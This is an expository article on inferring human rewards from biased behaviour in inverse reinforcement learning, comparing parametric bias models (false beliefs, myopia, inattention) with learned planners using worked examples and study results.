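The demonstrator at the pit differs from an optimal planner in one number, the believed chance of slipping. An observer who suspected this could keep exact value iteration and learn only that number, without training a network to copy the whole planner. Shah and colleagues did not try this, but their results led them to conclude that, for the foreseeable future, agents need a similar "middle ground" between learning freely from data and using what is known about human biases.

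Schwarzer and colleagues sort methods of reward inference into those that assume a model of behaviour and those that learn one. A planner with a few adjustable parameters partly assumes and partly learns its model, since the researcher chooses the kind of bias and the data determine its strength. Economists have long fitted models in a similar way. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists look for the preferences that make recorded choices most likely, solving the dynamic program again for each candidate set of preferences. But these economists generally assume that people are rational, and attribute apparent randomness to facts that the person could see and the observer couldn't.

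### One number for each bias

It is useful to know how much a correct model of a bias would help with inferring the reward before building a program to learn that bias. Chan and colleagues studied this by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time, using a parameter to set the strength of each change.

| Part of the equation | Simulated irrationality |
|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise |
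| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Loss aversion, with less and less sensitivity to larger amounts |
| Sum of present and future reward | Caring mostly about the best single moment |
| Discounting | Low discount factor; few planning steps; hyperbolic discounting |

To model the illusion of control, they raise every transition probability to the power n and rescale the results so they add up to 1. With n = 2, a 0.2 chance of slipping becomes 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64) ≈ 0.06. The demonstrator at the pit, who believes the chance is 0.05, has an n of about 2.1.

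They ran these simulated people in 20 random tasks, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 moves and used exact Bayesian inference, so none of the errors came from a poorly trained network. They scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the final probability it gave to the true reward. If all 64 rewards are equally likely at the start, the log loss is 4.16 for an observer who has seen no moves and 0.69 for one who has narrowed the rewards down to two.

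### The cost of the wrong model

An observer that treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10, could end with a higher log loss than the prior because it had become confident in the wrong reward. In one grid, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward because they never consider the larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer infers that the two rewards are nearly equal.

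This result isn't directly comparable with the Boltzmann assumption's better-looking results in 2019, because log loss penalises any confident error, while the 2019 score depends mostly on finding the best cell. The choice of β also matters, since an observer who assumed β = 0 would learn nothing from behaviour and keep the prior. Part of the poor result therefore comes from how strongly an observer with β = 10 updates on each move.

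The model of the bias doesn't have to be perfect. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who modeled the person as Boltzmann rational. This was true even when the observer confused two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon.

At the pit, an observer who correctly suspects an illusion of control but sets n to 1.5 thinks the demonstrator puts the risk at 0.11. From a switching point of 0.5, they infer a pit penalty of 4.5, which is well below the true value of 10 but closer than the 2.5 they would infer by assuming no bias. If they set n to 3, they infer 32.5. Knowing the type of bias helps only if the guess about its strength is reasonable, which is a good reason to learn the strength from data.

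### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that an irrational person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one, provided that the observer has enough data and the correct model. This was true of every type of irrationality except loss aversion, for at least one strength of each. With 30 moves, a strong optimist was the most informative. The researchers had expected a rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

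This is because a rational person may act the same way under many different rewards. Suppose the detour's penalty is 1 and the pit's penalty is either 10 or 40. An optimal planner takes the detour in both cases. The demonstrator who believes the chance of falling in is 0.05 takes the shortcut if the pit's penalty is 10, because 0.05 × 10 is less than 1, and takes the detour if it is 40. An observer who knows about this false belief can therefore infer the penalty from the demonstrator's choice. If the possible penalties were 3 and 10, only the optimal planner's choice would distinguish them. A bias therefore helps only when it makes the person choose differently under the rewards that the observer is unsure about.

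Noise helps more reliably. If one action is worth θ and the other is worth nothing, a rational person always takes the first for any positive θ. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% if θ is 2, so with enough choices the observer can work out θ. This may partly explain why the known-reward method recovered more from noisy demonstrators than from noiseless ones in 2019.

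They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a driver had to merge between two slower cars. The observer considered four possible strengths of the driver's preference for speed, which gives a starting log loss of 1.39. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, and the log loss fell only to 1.38. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road when that preference was strong enough, and the log loss fell to 0.69.

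Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they acknowledge that the robot needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from it. The observer in these comparisons had the exact model, including the strength of the bias, so the results show how much could be gained but not how a program would learn the model.

### Learning what a person believes about their actions

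Reddy and colleagues had already built a program that learns one kind of bias, a false belief about what each action does. It assumes that the person plans well given this belief, apart from Boltzmann noise. The program watches the person on tasks with known rewards and looks for believed transition probabilities T, and values Q for each task, that minimise:

−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

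The first sum is over the observed moves and is small when the values make those moves likely. The second is over states and actions and is zero when the values satisfy the soft Bellman equation under the believed probabilities. The constant ρ sets how strictly the program enforces that equation. At a pit with a known penalty of 10, the moves imply that the person values the shortcut at −0.5. The reward is fixed, so the program can satisfy the equation only by setting the believed chance of slipping to 0.05.

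One task is often not enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. If the person always heads for the same target, a belief that any action leads there would explain their moves. Reddy and colleagues dealt with this by using several tasks, so that one belief had to explain moves towards different targets. They also tried restricting the belief so that the person could only mistake one action's effect for another's.

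The program was tested on simulated people in a 7 × 7 grid, with 1,000 demonstrations for each target. Some confused the four movement buttons in the same way everywhere, and others confused them in different ways in different places. The program learned the first kind of confusion much more easily, and its accuracy rose with the number of targets. In a second simulation, a person thought that the arrow keys set an object's speed when they actually set its acceleration. The program correctly inferred that this person expected the object to move without inertia.

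When ordinary IRL used the learned belief instead of the true dynamics, it recovered accurate rewards from the people whose buttons were mixed up in the same way everywhere. A program that learned the rewards and the belief at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach. Reddy and colleagues write that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct belief is then usually too hard to learn.

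### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander. Each person played five unassisted games for each of nine landing pad positions, or 45 in total. Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. The program drew 100 random settings of these numbers and learned how much weight to give each setting as a description of what the players believed about the physics.

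The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The program found that their moves would have made more sense in a slower game, and that speed mattered much more than the other six numbers. It then used this estimate of what the players believed to assist them, replacing each control they chose with the one that would really take the craft where they expected it to go.

With assistance, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also changed controls more often, 84 times a minute instead of 18, and the craft's average speed fell by 30%.

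This is the best evidence from real people that a program can learn a useful bias from a modest amount of play. It is weaker evidence that the players held the belief the program inferred. Someone who knows the true speed but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people who know the real physics plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. A slower, steadier craft is also probably easier to land whatever the player believes, and the study didn't test another way of steadying it for comparison. The program was also given the players' goal of landing on the pad. Reddy and colleagues used only simulations to test whether the method could recover unknown rewards.

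### Inferring the reward and the false belief together

Gong and Zhang jointly infer a person's reward and beliefs about a robot, using ratings of the robot's behaviour instead of demonstrations. Their method, GeReL, assumes that the person imagines a policy the robot ought to follow, given that reward and those beliefs, and gives higher ratings the more likely the robot's moves are under that policy. GeReL starts with a probability distribution over rewards and another over beliefs, and adjusts both to fit the ratings.

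In a simulated grid, people wrongly thought that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were reversed. The rewards GeReL inferred were a distance of 12.2 from the true ones. A version that assumed people's beliefs were correct had a distance of 26.7 and inferred roughly the opposite of what they wanted.

The experimenters also asked people online to rate seven behaviours of a robot that fetches coffee and may carry an umbrella. Some saw a wheeled robot and others a humanoid, with 12 valid responses for each. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella, although the experimenters had made it less likely to. They also minded more if the humanoid got wet. GeReL inferred both differences correctly from the ratings, while the version that assumed correct beliefs inferred that people minded less if the humanoid got wet. However, the evidence that GeReL was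 right comes from two questions answered by two small groups.

Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method, because the theorem requires the planner itself to be unknown. Fixing the form of the planner excludes the minimiser and the planner that ignores its reward, but it doesn't determine whether the demonstrator at the pit puts the risk at 0.05 and faces a penalty of 10, or puts it at 0.2 and faces a penalty of 2.5. Gong and Zhang accept that this kind of ambiguity remains, and their method relies on its starting distributions to choose between the two explanations.

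Differences between people may help an observer infer their reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share one reward but each have their own discount factor. In many applications, an observer can then identify both the discount factors and the reward.

### Learning what a person pays attention to

A driver may know perfectly well that ice is slippery and still drive onto it because they didn't take it into account. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model people who plan optimally for a simplified version of the task that contains only some of its objects. They call this simplified version a construal. A person chooses a construal C at the start, with probability:

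P(C) ∝ exp[V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ φᵢ(C)]

V(C) is the reward the person would actually get by planning with only the objects in C. |C| is the number of those objects, so each adds 1 unit of mental effort. φᵢ counts the objects of one type, such as ice patches, and λᵢ is the person's bias towards noticing that type. If every λᵢ is zero, the person tends to notice whatever is worth the effort.

Suppose someone at the pit either overlooks it or sees it and knows the true chance of slipping, 0.2, and the detour's penalty is 1. Noticing the pit saves them 1 on average but takes 1 in effort, so with λ = 0 they notice it half the time. If they take the shortcut 95 times out of 100, λ must be about −3.

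A person's choice of construal is hidden, so the program computes the optimal policy for each possible construal by dynamic programming and multiplies the probabilities of the observed moves under that policy. It then averages these products over the construals, weighted by P(C), and searches for the λ values that make the observed paths most likely.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this on a small driving grid. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a cone and −100 for hitting a parked car. Ice made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 towards ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver produced 125 paths, five in each of 25 scenes.

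The program recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but the bias for parked cars less accurately. If overlooking a parked car means a certain loss of 100, even a bias of −50 can't make the driver overlook it, so drivers with biases of −50 and +50 behave identically. The program can measure a bias only if it is strong enough to change what drivers do, so its estimates for the most dangerous objects are the least reliable.

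They also checked whether ordinary IRL could explain such a driver by adjusting the reward. They took one driver who tended to ignore ice and let the IRL program fit a bonus for driving on ice, the discount factor, and two kinds of random error. The original driver used two ice patches about equally often. The fitted driver mostly used the first and sometimes never reached the goal. A richer set of possible rewards might have fitted better, but it would still have explained the driver's inattention as a liking for ice.

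### From grids to real traffic scenes

Banerjee and colleagues ran a more realistic test on ten scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Exact planning was no longer practical, so they used an existing driving network and hid vehicles from it to imitate inattention. Each construal contained only one other vehicle, and the three biases concerned how that vehicle was moving and where it was relative to the driver.

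The test used 215 simulated drivers with 80 paths each, or about 12 minutes of driving per driver. The program recovered all three biases reliably, and needed at least about that much driving to do so. The test favoured the program, though, because the same network generated the driving and interpreted it. A human driver would differ from the network in other ways, and the program might misclassify those differences as inattention.

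In all these experiments, the program was given the reward and inferred only the bias, which corresponds to the first line of the known-reward method. Banerjee and colleagues leave for future work inferring rewards and attention together, testing on human behaviour, and modelling people who notice new things along the way.

### A few numbers or a whole network

The table compares these methods with the two from 2019. The demonstration counts for Reddy et al. and for Gong and Zhang come from their studies of people, and the other counts come from simulations.

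| Method | Known beforehand | Learned | Data for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Rewards of the training tasks, true dynamics | Believed dynamics | 45 games |
| Gong and Zhang | True dynamics, features that matter to the reward | Reward and believed dynamics | 7 ratings |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Reward, true dynamics, types of object | Three attention biases | 80 or 125 paths |
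| Shah and colleagues, known-reward | Rewards of 7,000 grids | Whole planner, then rewards | 8,000 full policies |
| Shah and colleagues, optimal-start | That the person is close to optimal | Whole planner and rewards | 8,000 full policies |

Methods with few parameters need far less data, partly because there is less to estimate. In Lunar Lander, the program only had to compare 100 candidate beliefs, and one of the seven numbers in each belief mattered far more than the rest. The researchers had also greatly narrowed the problem by deciding where to look for the mistake.

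That decision can be wrong. Suppose a person at the pit knows that the chance of slipping is 0.2 but discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. The pit is three moves away, so its penalty of 10 counts for a quarter, while the detour's penalty is immediate and counts in full. The person values the shortcut at −0.2 × 10 / 4 = −0.5, as the overconfident demonstrator does. A program that can learn no bias except false beliefs infers that the person believes the chance is 0.05, and it fits their behaviour perfectly. At another pit with the same penalty, only one move away, the person switches to the detour when its penalty falls below 0.2 × 10 / 2 = 1. The program divides 1 by 0.05 and infers that the pit's penalty is 20. Assuming no bias would give 5, so modelling the wrong bias has replaced an underestimate by a factor of two with an overestimate by the same factor.

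Known rewards can help a researcher detect a wrong bias model. If the program knew the penalty at both pits, it would need a belief of 0.05 to explain one and 0.1 to explain the other, so no single belief would fit. A flexible network makes such an error harder to detect, because it can adjust many weights until it fits both. But it might correctly learn that distance matters, which the false-belief planner can't do. In 2019, the known-reward method did best on the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, although it was given no information about discounting.

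The advantage of exact planning also shrinks as tasks grow. Rawat and Rust note that the number of states rises exponentially with the number of quantities that describe them. Lunar Lander has nine, so a grid with only ten points for each would have a billion states. Reddy and colleagues therefore approximated the values with a small network, and Banerjee and colleagues used a pretrained one for traffic. In both cases the bias is still a few numbers that a researcher can inspect, but network errors can distort those numbers, as they distorted the rewards in 2019.

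None of these researchers tried a planner with few parameters on the twelve demonstrators from 2019. An exact planner with adjustable settings for noise, the believed chance of slipping, hyperbolic discounting and the planning horizon would cover all twelve. It would probably need far fewer than 8,000 policies and recover more reward than the network did. But a fair comparison would also need demonstrators with biases that the planner's designers hadn't thought of, since those biases were the reason for learning the planner.
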